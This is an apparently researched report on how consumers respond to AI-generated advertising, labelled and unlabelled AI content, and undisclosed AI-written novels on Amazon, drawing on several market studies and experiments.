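If looking AI-made were the main problem with AI advertising, ads that pass as human work should do as well as the real thing. Ipsos, a market research company, and Syracuse University put this to the test with 20 video ads for 10 brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa, and 3,000 American viewers. Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026) describes how they made the AI versions:

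1. Google's Gemini studied an existing 30-second ad and worked out the brief that could have produced it, such as the audience, the message and the tone.
2. Gemini used the brief to invent a new ad and write a list of shots.
3. OpenAI's video model, Sora 2, turned the list into a finished ad.

The team generated some ads several times to remove obvious mistakes, such as people eating strangely, but did not edit the videos. According to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026), the team used only human ads from before 2021 to make sure nobody had used AI tools on them.

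Two accounts of the same study disagree on how many viewers recognised the AI ads, but in both, most did not. Ipsos reports that 25% of the people who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Syracuse University reports 13%, and says that viewers suspected the human ads just as often.

The human ads still scored 14% higher on Ipsos' measure of short-term sales effect and 17% higher on its measure of long-term effect on the brand. Viewers were also more likely to find them entertaining (55% versus 48%) and eye-catching (56% versus 52%).

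Suspicion of AI can hardly explain this gap. The human-made ads scored 14% higher, which means the AI ads scored about 12% lower. If only a quarter of viewers were suspicious, they would have had to cut their scores by about half to cause the whole gap. By comparison, the AI label on creative writing lowered ratings by about 6%. And if Syracuse is right that viewers suspected both kinds of ad equally often, suspicion cannot explain any of the gap.

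The ads' content is a better explanation. AI did well with simple ads that showed a problem and a product that solves it, such as Febreze air fresheners. It did worse when the ad needed a story. The best ad was a human-made holiday story for Chewy, a pet-supplies shop, while the AI version was only average. Fiat's brief asked for a defiant, playful ad with subtle humour, but the AI's attempt was among the least moving in the set, and making it look more human-made would not have made it funnier.

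Ten pairs of ads are too few to show how AI and human ads compare in general, however many people watch them. The test also favoured the human ads, which came from professional teams working for large brands and which some viewers may have remembered. Nobody edited the AI ads, although most companies would. Ipsos says its scores track real sales, but they are predictions, and the study did not measure purchases.

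INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a carefully designed AI system whose ads got more clicks than human designers' ads, and also beat those from an AI model optimised only for attractive pictures. An advertiser with weak AI ads may therefore gain more from a better system, or from a person with a good idea, than from making the ads look less AI-made.

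The Ipsos viewers also had much stronger opinions about AI ads in general than about the ones they watched. When asked to compare ads made with and without AI, 46% said the ones made without it are more emotionally engaging, and 18% said the ones made with it are. Their ratings of the AI and non-AI ads they watched differed by only a few points.

### What advertising executives believe

Advertisers can respond to consumers' dislike of AI only if they know about it, and many seem not to. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade association for digital advertising, surveyed 104 American advertising executives and 505 consumers aged 16 to 43 between October 2025 and January 2026. IAB (2026) reports that 82% of the executives thought that consumers in this age group felt positive about AI-generated ads, but only 45% of the consumers did.

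The gap of 37 percentage points is far too large to be due to sampling error. The IAB also says the gap has widened from 32 points in 2024, but this is much less certain because the earlier survey had only 75 executives and 300 consumers. With samples that small, a five-point change could easily be due to chance.

The executives may have misjudged consumers by even more than the survey suggests. In the IAB survey's youngest group, aged 16 to 27, 39% felt negative about AI ads. Gallup found 66% among Americans aged 18 to 29, though the two surveys asked different questions. The IAB also surveyed only people who engage with ads, who may be more tolerant than most.

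IAB is more optimistic about disclosure. It reports that 73% of the consumers said clear disclosure would either make them more likely to buy or make no difference, and calls transparency "a trust builder, not a deterrent". But the 73% includes people whose decision would not change, and their answers are not evidence that disclosure builds trust. Up to 27% could also be less likely to buy, and they could outnumber those who would be more likely to.

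An executive who believes that young people like AI ads has no reason to disguise them, and might even advertise that AI made them. In the survey, 46% of executives associated brands that use AI with innovation. If executives learn what their customers really think, some will use less AI, some will make better ads, and others will follow EMARKETER's advice and keep the AI out of sight.

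## AI labels on live advertisements, car listings and TikTok videos

Advertisers considering disclosing their use of AI worry that a label will hurt their business. In August 2026 the IAB published a voluntary framework on when ads need a label, and cited the 31% fall in clicks as a reason not to label everything (PPC Land, *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*, 2026). Under the framework, an ad needs a label if its use of AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. The lamp seller's picture would probably need one, because the IAB's examples include a shop that generates furniture images without photographing the furniture or the room.

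The 31% figure comes from a single test on beauty products. Studies of a car-sales site and of TikTok also measured how real audiences responded to labels, and found quite different results.

### Beauty advertisements with an AI label

In *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, Lee, Todri and colleagues (2025) compared ads made by human designers, human-made ads edited by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. They ran a laboratory experiment and a field test.

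Both of the study's well-known figures come from a field test on the Google Display Network, which places banner ads on websites and apps. The abstract links the first figure, a gain of up to 19% in clicks for ads made entirely by AI, to the field test. It gives no setting for the second, a loss of up to 31.5% when an ad discloses AI, but The Decoder attributes that to the field test too. The laboratory experiment measured opinions. People found the AI-edited ads less realistic, which made them less keen to buy, and found the fully AI-made ads more emotionally engaging. They also rated identical images lower when they knew that AI had made them.

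Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* reports the field data. Google showed ten versions of the ads a total of 105,999 times, and people clicked 4,026 times. Dataïads sells AI advertising tools, so it has an interest in the 19% figure.

| Advertisement | Click-through rate | Clicks per 100,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| Made by human experts | 3.73% | 3,730 |
| Made entirely by AI, no label | 4.44% | 4,440 |
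| With an AI label | 2.56% | 2,560 |

The 31.5% fall in click rate appears to compare labelled AI ads with unlabelled human ads. The Decoder describes it that way, and the labelled ads' rate of 2.56% is about 31% below the human ads' 3.73%. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025), however, presents the fall as the effect of telling consumers about the AI, which suggests a comparison between the same ad with and without a label. If the labelled ads were the fully AI-made ones, the label cut their click rate from 4.44% to 2.56%, or by 42%. If 31.5% is instead the effect of the label alone, a labelled AI ad would have a click rate of about 3.04%.

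On either reading, an unlabelled AI ad gets the most clicks, a human-made ad comes second and a labelled AI ad comes last. An advertiser would therefore get the most clicks by using AI without disclosing it, or by hiring a designer if AI ads must be labelled.

If Google split the showings evenly, each version had about 10,600, and a gap between click rates of 3.73% and 2.56% is very unlikely to be luck. The cause of the gap is less clear. Google normally targets ads using data on who clicks on what, so the labelled ads may have reached different people. The click rates were also about five times Taboola's average, which suggests an unusual audience or unusual placements. Any words added to a small banner also compete with the product for attention. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), an early report on three experiments with eye tracking, found that AI labels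 attract people's first glances and draw attention away from the persuasive parts of an ad. Testing a banner with an equally prominent but harmless label, such as "new season", would show how much of the loss has to do with AI.

The test also did not track what people did after clicking. People click on a banner out of curiosity as well as a wish to buy, and the car study shows how much the two can differ.

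### AI summaries of car reviews

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment on a large Asian car-sales site from November 2024 to August 2025. (Ghose also worked on the beauty-ad study.) The 152,634 users were viewing cars priced at about $62,000 on average. Some saw no summary of the customer reviews. The rest saw either a balanced summary, which gave strengths and weaknesses (for example, that a car is spacious but hard to park), or a positive-only summary, which left out the weaknesses. Both types appeared with the label "AI-Generated", the label "Human Editor-Generated" or no label, making six versions in all.

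| Review summary | Users | Dealer appointments requested | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21,153 | 1,741 | 60 |
| Balanced, no label | 21,722 | 1,752 | 70 |
| Balanced, human label | 21,807 | 1,709 | 97 |
| Balanced, AI label | 22,571 | 2,164 | 38 |
| Positive-only, no label | 21,830 | 1,934 | 85 |
| Positive-only, human label | 21,824 | 1,905 | 110 |
| Positive-only, AI label | 21,727 | 1,768 | 87 |

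The AI label on a balanced summary raised appointment requests from 81 to 96 per 1,000 users but cut purchases from 3.2 to 1.7. The site made one sale for every 57 appointment requests with the label, compared with one for every 25 without it. If the data had ended at appointment requests, as the beauty test's data ended at clicks, the label would have looked good for business.

Choi and colleagues also estimated these effects with a regression that allows for each car's price, brand and reviews, and for what each user had searched for before. Compared with the unlabelled balanced summary, the AI label has a coefficient of 0.089 for appointments and −0.204 for purchases. These are probit coefficients, which measure shifts along a bell curve, so they need converting:

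1. In the unlabelled group, about 0.1% of the times a user looked at a particular car led to a purchase. On a bell curve, 0.1% is the area beyond 3.09 standard deviations.
2. The label moves that cut-off by 0.204, to about 3.29.
3. The area beyond 3.29 is about 0.05%, so the label roughly halves purchases.
4. The same steps for appointments, starting from 2.5%, give about 3.1%, an increase of a little over a fifth.

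The finding about purchases rests on only 38 sales in one group and 70 in another. If purchases are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in a thousand comparisons. But the counts are compatible with a drop in purchases of anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The study's seven groups also allow 42 comparisons (21 pairs, each with two outcomes), and about two of them would look significant by luck alone. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, raised this problem when he discussed the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference. He also doubted that the "AI disclosure paradox", the researchers' name for more appointments and fewer sales, is a general effect, because it appears in only a couple of the groups.

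Holtz suggested estimating the effect of each feature across all the groups that share it. A rough way to do this is to add up the purchases, which gives 125 for the two groups with an AI label, 155 for the two with no label, and 207 for the two with a human label. Compared with no label, the AI label groups made about 21% fewer purchases per user, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The human label groups made about 33% more, which is a clearer difference. Pooling the groups changes which result looks most solid, though it could hide a real difference between balanced and positive-only summaries.

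That result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants honest labels, because the version that sold the most cars was credited to a human editor and omitted every weakness. The credit was presumably false, since the study's title refers to AI-generated summaries.

Choi and colleagues attribute the paradox to trust in AI. They argue that buyers think AI has processed many reviews, so an AI label makes the whole summary more believable. Believing the listed strengths gives buyers a reason to visit a dealer, but the weaknesses weigh more heavily when they are about to commit $62,000. In support, they found that both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, where AI would have had more material to summarize.

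The results for positive-only summaries fit this explanation only partly. These summaries listed no weaknesses for the label to make more believable, so the label should not have hurt sales, and it didn't (87 purchases against 85). But it should also have increased appointments by making the strengths more believable, and it reduced them from 1,934 to 1,768. Buyers may become suspicious when an AI summary supposedly based on all the information lists nothing bad, though the experiment did not test this.

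If the explanation is right even for the balanced summaries, customers bought fewer cars because they took the AI's warnings seriously. That would give the car site a reason to hide AI even from customers who don't dislike it. Some of the lost sales, worth about $2 million, may have been cars that the buyers would have regretted buying.

### Labelled videos on TikTok

TikTok requires creators to disclose AI-made content. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared posts from before and after the rule and ran online experiments to find out why labels matter. A later version of the paper, summarized in Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with an AI disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall.

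The TikTok disclosures were not randomly assigned. A creator's labelled videos may be weaker than the rest, or TikTok's software may recommend them to fewer people. Either would reduce likes even if no viewer cared about the label. But Carney and colleagues also report eight preregistered experiments in which the researchers decided who saw a disclosure, and disclosure reduced engagement in those too.

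The researchers attribute the loss to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that a follower feels with a creator who doesn't know them. After a disclosure, people thought the creator had put in 15.6% less effort and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The researchers also tested and rejected the explanations that people worried about quality, were wary of artificial content or disliked AI in general.

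The most useful experiment varied how much effort the AI seemed to require. According to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, people who read that a creator had used Photoshop's neural filters, a set of AI editing tools, saw more effort than people who read a generic AI label, and the loss of connection disappeared. This is better evidence for the role of effort than Raj and colleagues had for stories, since they measured perceived effort but didn't vary it. However, mentioning Photoshop also suggests that the creator edited a real picture, so people may have been reacting to a smaller share of AI as well as to harder work. The researchers seem to have become more careful about this. The abstract of the 2025 version of *Made with AI* attributes the weaker connection to reduced effort, while the published abstract does so only "in part".

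This mechanism poses less risk to a lamp shop than to a creator, because few people feel a bond with a shop that sells table lamps. Those who do probably follow the person who makes the lamps.

### Tests that found little or no harm

The Drum, a marketing magazine, and System1, a company that tests ads, showed AI-made ads with and without labels to more than 1,500 consumers. Rewarx's *AI Disclosure Labels Don't Hurt Ad Performance* reports that the ads averaged 1.20 stars with a label and 1.18 without on System1's measure of emotional response. Rewarx sells AI product photography, so it has a reason to publicise the result. System1's scale runs from 1 to 5.9 stars, so the ads scored near the bottom even without a label, which left little room for a label to lower their scores.

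MediaScience, a research company, tested four label formats on video ads with 900 Americans. TV Tech's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports no decline in any measure of performance. But Marketing Dive reports that 56% of those who saw an icon enjoyed the ad, compared with 63% of those who saw no label and about 70% of those who saw a text label. Brand attitude was also lower with the icon, at 44% compared with 51% without a label, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*.

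Each of the five groups had about 180 people, so differences between them have a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The seven-point loss from the icon and the seven-point gain from text could both be chance. "No decline" means only that the study didn't detect one, and it could easily have missed a decline as large as the 7% on TikTok.

Sherlock Communications describes a 2025 experiment with 911 participants in which labels helped people recognise AI content but did not significantly change how likely they said they were to like, comment on or share it. This experiment, too, could easily miss a small effect such as TikTok's 7%, which was measured across more than a million posts. None of these studies rules out a small penalty, but they make a loss of 31% or more look unusual and suggest that an advertiser with a good ad and a discreet text label may lose very little.

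### Products for which a label costs more

MediaCat's *AI disclosure* summarises eight studies by Patil and Rice (2026), some with data from Meta. People who saw an AI disclosure thought little effort had gone into the ad and assumed that the product was low-quality too. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the ad promoted the efficiency of machines. A label may therefore do more harm to an ad for a hand-turned wooden lamp than to one for a mass-produced desk light, because the lamp's buyer is paying partly for the maker's care.

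MediaCat puts the average loss at 2.23 percentage points of click-through rate, which is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A loss of that size would be more than half of the clicks on the human beauty ads, and it is larger than the entire click-through rate of Taboola's average ad, 0.71%.

The message of a post also matters. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* describes two experiments in which 325 and 371 people looked at Instagram profiles with different labels. According to Sherlock Communications, engagement fell most for fully AI-generated content and less for AI-enhanced content, and both drops were larger for emotional posts than for factual ones. This resembles the difference between fiction and policy arguments, but here the same researchers tested both emotional and factual posts.

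Experience with virtual influencers may change how people react to disclosure. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a large randomised field experiment with computer-generated influencers. Very realistic influencers generally did harm when they disclosed that they were computer-generated, but people with that experience engaged more with them than with less human-looking ones.

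### Wording that stresses human effort

If people object to a lack of effort, a label that mentions human work should put them off less than one that mentions only AI. Kerim and colleagues found that attitudes and perceived authenticity fell further as the label's wording suggested more automation. Labels shown before the ad also had a worse effect than those shown with it or afterwards. MediaCat describes a small student study from Sweden's Linnaeus University in which people aged 18 to 30 trusted ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they called "cheap" and "lazy".

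"Human supervision" at least describes a task, unlike the vague "a person using AI", for which Raj and colleagues' readers gave writers no credit. But the Linnaeus evidence comes from interviews, and people who compare two phrases side by side in an interview read them far more closely than shoppers do.

In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found more detailed labels on AI images clearer and more trustworthy, and were no less willing to engage with the images.

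Science Says recommends that creators write a statement such as "I spent 20 minutes on this visual". If the claim is true, viewers learn something they care about, but they can't check it. The lamp seller could claim "human supervision" after only glancing at the picture. Labels that describe human effort reduce the reward for hiding AI, but they also give sellers a reason to exaggerate that effort.

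Consumers' reactions also depend on who adds the label. In Walton College of Business' *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?*, Daniel Villanova describes research on replies to online reviews, in which consumers reacted less negatively when a company disclosed its own use of AI than when the review platform added a tag. A seller who expects the platform to label a picture anyway therefore has a reason to label it first.

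### What people assume when there is no label

Few advertisers label AI-made ads. Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged one in 11 files as containing AI-made media. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed it, according to *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). The software will have flagged some human work by mistake, but labelling would still be rare at any plausible error rate.

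When hardly anybody labels AI content, buyers learn almost nothing from a missing label and rely on their own suspicions. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-made. Those who believed an image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures. Still, average demand for the newsletter was nearly the same for both images, as one would expect if people suspected both.

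This means the cost of a label depends on what other sellers do. Suppose shoppers think half of all lamp pictures are AI-made, and a picture they know to be AI-made loses 20% of its orders:

- If nobody labels, shoppers give every picture a 50% chance of being AI-made, so an unlabelled one already loses about 10%. Adding a label costs another 10 points.
- If nine in ten sellers of AI pictures label them, only five of every 55 unlabelled pictures are AI-made. An unlabelled picture then loses about 2%, and a label costs about 18 points.

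If honest labelling of AI content became widespread, sellers who still hid their use of AI would gain nearly twice as much from hiding it. The IAB's framework warns of a similar problem, the implied-truth effect, in which people find unlabelled content more credible because other content carries a label. The calculation assumes that shoppers notice how common labels are and adjust their suspicions accordingly. Participants in Adena and colleagues' study often could not remember where a picture had come from, and labels did little to correct their mistakes, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

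## Undisclosed AI novels on Amazon

Few advertisers label AI content, and self-published novelists on Amazon seem to label it even less. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels and found none that disclosed whether it contained AI text. Its records cover more than three years of real sales, so they reflect authors' earnings more closely than experiments in which readers give up a few cents to finish a story.

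### Measuring AI text in whole novels

The novels are e-books in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five big American publishers supplied daily sales figures up to 29 June 2026. The researchers dropped books that had never ranked among Amazon's 1.5 million best sellers, then drew a random sample within each genre. The results therefore cover only books that sold at least a little.

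The team got the full texts from authors, libraries and Amazon, and ran every chapter through Pangram, a detector that splits text into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the share of its passages with any label other than "Human Written". Chakrabarty and colleagues call anything above 25% "substantial AI text". The score may include passages that a person drafted and AI reworked, so a book that scores 30% need not be 30% machine-written.

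### Lower sales per book and a growing share

For each book, the researchers added up advance orders and the first 90 days of sales. Books with substantial AI text made up 20.0% of the titles but 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue. On average, they sold about 47% fewer copies than books with no detected AI text. The paper also reports results for other cut-offs, which can be subtracted from one another to get a finer breakdown.

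| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of sales | Sales per title, compared with the average book |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 14% above |
| Up to 10% | 12.2% | 12.2% | Equal |
| 10 to 25% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 18% below |
| 25 to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 16% below |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 47% below |

Novels with only a little AI text sold about as well as the average book. Readers in the study by Raj and colleagues rated stories lower even for partial AI use, so a novelist who used AI for a few pages seems to lose little by hiding it and could lose more by disclosing it.

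The launch figures pool all releases since 2023, when few novelists used AI. The quarterly share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from 0.2% in early 2023 to 20.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Their share of the top 25 places in each genre rose from 1.2% to 23.3%. Both figures cover only the sample, which is recent, mostly self-published genre fiction, and not all the books Amazon sells.

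The best seller among these books brought in $643,000 in its first year on 80,431 sales. The top 15 each earned at least $220,000, and one pen name made $1.7 million from eight titles. The researchers estimated these sums by multiplying units sold by price, without deducting Amazon's share. The records do not separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, so readers may have spent less than these estimates.

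Most AI novels earned far less than the top 15. The 1,753 with a full year of data and some revenue earned an average of about $18,500.

### Amazon asks authors but does not tell buyers

Self-published authors mostly sell on Amazon through its publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP). In September 2023, KDP began requiring them to declare AI-generated content (Cader, 2023, *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*). Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* distinguish AI-generated content from "AI-assisted" content, which authors need not declare.

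| What the author did | Amazon's term | Must the author tell Amazon? |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write a chapter, then rewrote it heavily | AI-generated | Yes |
| Used an AI-made cover or translation | AI-generated | Yes |
| Wrote a chapter, then had AI edit it | AI-assisted | No |
| Took plot ideas from AI, then wrote the chapter | AI-assisted | No |

As Dibia points out, Amazon does not show the declaration to customers, so a novel's sales page looks the same whether its author declared AI text, had none to declare or lied. An author who wants readers to know has to add a notice, while thousands of competing books have none.

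An author in the sample who told readers nothing may still have followed Amazon's rule. Some may have declared their AI use to Amazon. Others may have used AI only for editing, which Amazon doesn't require them to declare, though Pangram could still flag the edited passages. Authors also have little reason to lie to Amazon, because it keeps their answers private and an honest one doesn't reduce their sales. They would have much more reason to lie if Amazon showed the answers to buyers.

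The rule doesn't seem to have become stricter. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares archived copies of the guidelines with the current page and finds the same wording on AI throughout. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the archived pages. It reports that the change in 2026 was instead a limit of two new titles per format per week. That would still allow 104 e-books a year.

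In *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026), an Amazon spokesperson said the company removes books that violate its guidelines, "whether AI-generated or not". This policy can protect customers from bad books, but it doesn't help those who would rather avoid AI-written books even if they're good.

Some authors choose not to disclose their AI use. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes a Guardian interview with the romance novelist Coral Hart, who has used AI to write 370 novels under 21 pen names since 2025 and reports earning "high six figures". Hart also teaches courses on writing with AI and advises other authors not to disclose it unless the law requires them to, saying that those who disclose "get death threats, they get called names". Such threats would give authors a reason to hide AI use even if disclosure did not reduce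 sales. However, this is one author's account and does not show how often this happens.

### The cancellation of *Shy Girl*

Hidden AI use, or the suspicion of it, can end a book deal. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. According to The Washington Times (2026), it received good early reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, before many readers began to suspect the use of AI. Hachette, one of the largest publishers, released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for spring 2026.

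Readers complained about the book for months with little effect (Publishers Weekly, 2026). In March 2026, The New York Times presented Hachette with evidence that AI had written much of it. Hachette cancelled the American edition a day later. It also withdrew the British edition.

Ballard denies using AI and says a hired editor did, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026). Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, notes that nobody has settled how the book was written and that Hachette made no definitive statement on the claims. The case shows how much a credible accusation can harm an author, but not what happens to an author who is known to have hidden AI use.

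*Shy Girl* attracted this attention partly because it was successful. A newspaper has little reason to investigate a novel with 200 buyers, and Amazon risks less of its reputation on any one self-published book than Hachette does on a novel it chose to publish. So the risk of exposure is lowest for the many AI novels that sell modestly, and it rises when an author has more to lose.

Pen names reduce the risk further. Hart's 370 novels average about 18 per name, so exposure of one name would endanger roughly a twentieth of the catalogue rather than all of it, provided nobody connected that name with the others.

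In November 2026, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write *Wild Horse Country* after an agent had reportedly dropped the novel. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it. Authors who never use AI now have a reason to keep such evidence, or to seek one of the certificates some organisations offer for human-made work.

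### "AI-generated" as an insult and as an accusation

Journalists never notice most self-published books, so any public suspicion is likely to appear in customer reviews. Only 4.4% of the critical reviews in Dibia's sample of 78 Amazon bestsellers alleged AI authorship. The share was much higher for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, but that figure is based on just 13 such reviews of three books. Accusations are probably even rarer among all reviews, because the sample favours critical reviews that other shoppers found helpful.

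Dibia uses the term "ambient suspicion" for cases where reviewers call a book "AI-generated" but mean that it is generic. Two reviewers made the accusation against books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. All six accusations in the computer security category were about exam guides, which follow a published list of topics and are formulaic whoever writes them. Dibia could classify 36 accusations by the evidence reviewers gave, and in seven of these the reviewers gave none.

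Other reviewers make a factual claim and give evidence for it. One wrote that a gardening guide's author did not exist and that its photos showed the wrong plants. Another noticed a character in a colouring book with leaves growing out of its head. Dibia uses the term "corroborated suspicion" for cases where several reviewers independently accuse the same book and cite this sort of evidence. Eight of the 78 books drew more than one accusation, and reviewers of four of those pointed to concrete signs of how the book was made.

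Readers are also more likely to blame AI for a book's faults when the book is about AI. Among reviewers who strongly complained that a book was shallow, 13.0% also suspected AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about history, self-help or gardening. The categories differ in other ways, such as how many of their books are self-published, so some of the extra suspicion may be justified.

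Authors can address concrete evidence of AI use, such as wrong plant photos or an unconvincing biography of an invented author. Replacing the photos improves the book, but a more convincing biography only makes the deception harder to detect. Giving up AI offers little protection from general suspicion, because a human-written exam guide can sound as formulaic as an AI-written one.

Suspicion didn't visibly hurt the bestsellers. Books with at least one accusation had a median rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7.0 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* kept an average of 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews even though half of its 18 most helpful critical reviews said that AI had written it. But as Dibia acknowledges, every book in the sample was already a bestseller, so the study could not have included any book that suspicion had kept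 off the list.

### Why AI novels sell fewer copies

Readers' aversion to AI could explain part of the 47% gap in sales per title, but probably not most of it. Nobody told these readers which novels contained AI text, so they could avoid them only by guessing, perhaps from the cover, the free sample or other people's reviews. For aversion to explain the whole gap, nearly half of the potential buyers would have to suspect AI and refuse the book because of it. That seems too many, given how poorly most people identify AI text in studies. The cover may be a better clue than the text, since an author who has AI write the novel may well use it for the cover too.

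AI novels may also be worse. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an earlier study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that books flagged as AI-written based on short previews had lower ratings and weaker sales. People who rate a novel have usually read some of it, so low ratings suggest disappointment with the writing, though a few raters may have guessed that AI wrote it. Lower quality would also explain why the novels with the most AI text sold worst.

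Publishing many books would lower sales per title even if readers liked AI novels as much as other novels. Of the 385 pen names that released more AI novels after their first, 287 published faster than before. The most productive quarter released 60.5% of these later novels, and a few pen names published dozens of books a year. An author publishing at that rate has little time to promote each book, and each new book competes with the earlier ones for the same fans.

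Many of the pen names may also have had no established readers. Of 824 with at least one substantially AI-written novel, 450 first appeared in the sample with that book. The other 374 had earlier novels in the sample, and comparing each author's AI novel sales with sales of their earlier books would remove much of the difference in readership.

The gap has also changed over time. The table gives average launch revenue for books that sold at least one copy.

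| Release date | No AI text | Substantial AI text | AI novels' revenue as a share of the others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $23,877 | $5,776 | 24% |
| 2024 | $24,316 | $11,135 | 46% |
| 2025 | $19,739 | $11,576 | 59% |
| January to March 2026 | $15,524 | $11,487 | 74% |

Average revenue for AI novels nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. Better models may have written better books, or books that fewer people recognised as AI-made. After that, revenue for AI novels hardly changed, while revenue for novels without AI text fell by 36%. The recent narrowing of the revenue gap therefore does not show that readers have come to like AI novels more.

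Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to crowding, because the number of novels grew much faster than readers' spending on them. Between 2023 and 2025, average revenue for books with no AI text fell in seven of eight genres and rose only in fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last. This pattern supports their explanation, but a comparison of eight genres with different readers cannot rule out other causes. If they are right, human authors lose income to AI novels partly because readers who would prefer a human author cannot tell which books were written by one.

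Readers may also choose less carefully when a bad choice costs them nothing extra, whether they are trying to avoid AI or just dull books. Kindle Unlimited subscribers can try a novel without paying extra for it. In genres where more of the novels were available through the subscription, the sales-share lead of books with no AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. But this comparison rests on only six genres, and a loan counts the same no matter how soon the reader gives up on the book.

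### How detector errors affect the gap

In its own tests, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts as AI-written. If the same rate applied independently to each passage, a human-written novel of 200 passages would have about an 8% chance of at least one false flag. Some of the novels with "light" AI text may therefore contain none, which would help explain why that group sells nearly as well as the human-written novels. Such random errors could almost never cause more than 25% of a human-written novel to be flagged.

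Missed AI text could distort the gap more. Dibia notes that detectors miss nearly all the output of a model fine-tuned on one author's books. The study would count such novels as human. Authors who work this hard on style may also write books that sell better. If so, the study compares the most easily detected AI novels with a mix of human novels and well-disguised AI novels, which makes AI novels as a whole look less successful than they are.

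### What a test with labels would add

Chakrabarty and colleagues raise the possibility that AI novels sell better when their use of AI is not disclosed, but say they lack the data to test it. Every AI novel in their sample was unlabelled, so they had no labelled ones for comparison.

Amazon could run the missing test using the AI declarations it already holds. It would show a notice such as "contains AI-generated text" to a random half of the visitors to a declared novel's page, and no notice to the other half. Both groups would see the same book at the same price, so the difference in sales revenue would measure the disclosure penalty.

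Suppose 5% of visitors normally buy the book (an invented figure). If the notice cut sales by 6%, about the size of the drop in story ratings, Amazon would need roughly 84,000 visitors in each half of the test for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. To detect a 31% drop, like the fall in clicks on the beauty ads, it would need only about 3,200 in each half. Few self-published authors could attract the larger number with one novel, but Amazon could combine data from thousands of novels.

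Kindle Unlimited data could help separate dislike of AI from disappointment with the book, because Amazon pays authors in the programme for pages read and so has to record how far readers get. If a notice disclosing AI use led fewer people to open a novel, but those who opened it read just as far, the notice would be putting people off before they had judged the writing. If readers who saw no notice also gave up on AI novels sooner than on comparable novels by people, the writing itself would be a problem that hiding its origin would not fix.

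A similar test on human novels could compare pages with and without the notice "written without AI", and show how much an author gains by proving that no AI was used. For the AI novels, Amazon would have to use declarations that authors made before they heard of the test, because some would stop declaring AI text once they expected buyers to see their answers.

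## Hiding AI use and being found out

An author or seller who hides AI use avoids the disclosure penalty, but someone else may reveal it. Researchers have mostly compared disclosure with exposure in workplaces, where people know whose work they are judging. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments, all of which found that people trusted someone less for disclosing AI use. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to Ober (2025) in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

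### Thirteen experiments on trust

The experiments tested disclosure of AI use by supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and artists, and by organisations such as investment funds. Ober reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning he or she had used AI for grading, that investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

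The distrust does not seem to come only from handing work to someone else. In a blog post about the experiments, the academic Glessmer (2025) notes that students also had less trust in a professor who used AI than in one who used a human teaching assistant. People even trusted a person working with AI less than an AI system doing the same task alone.

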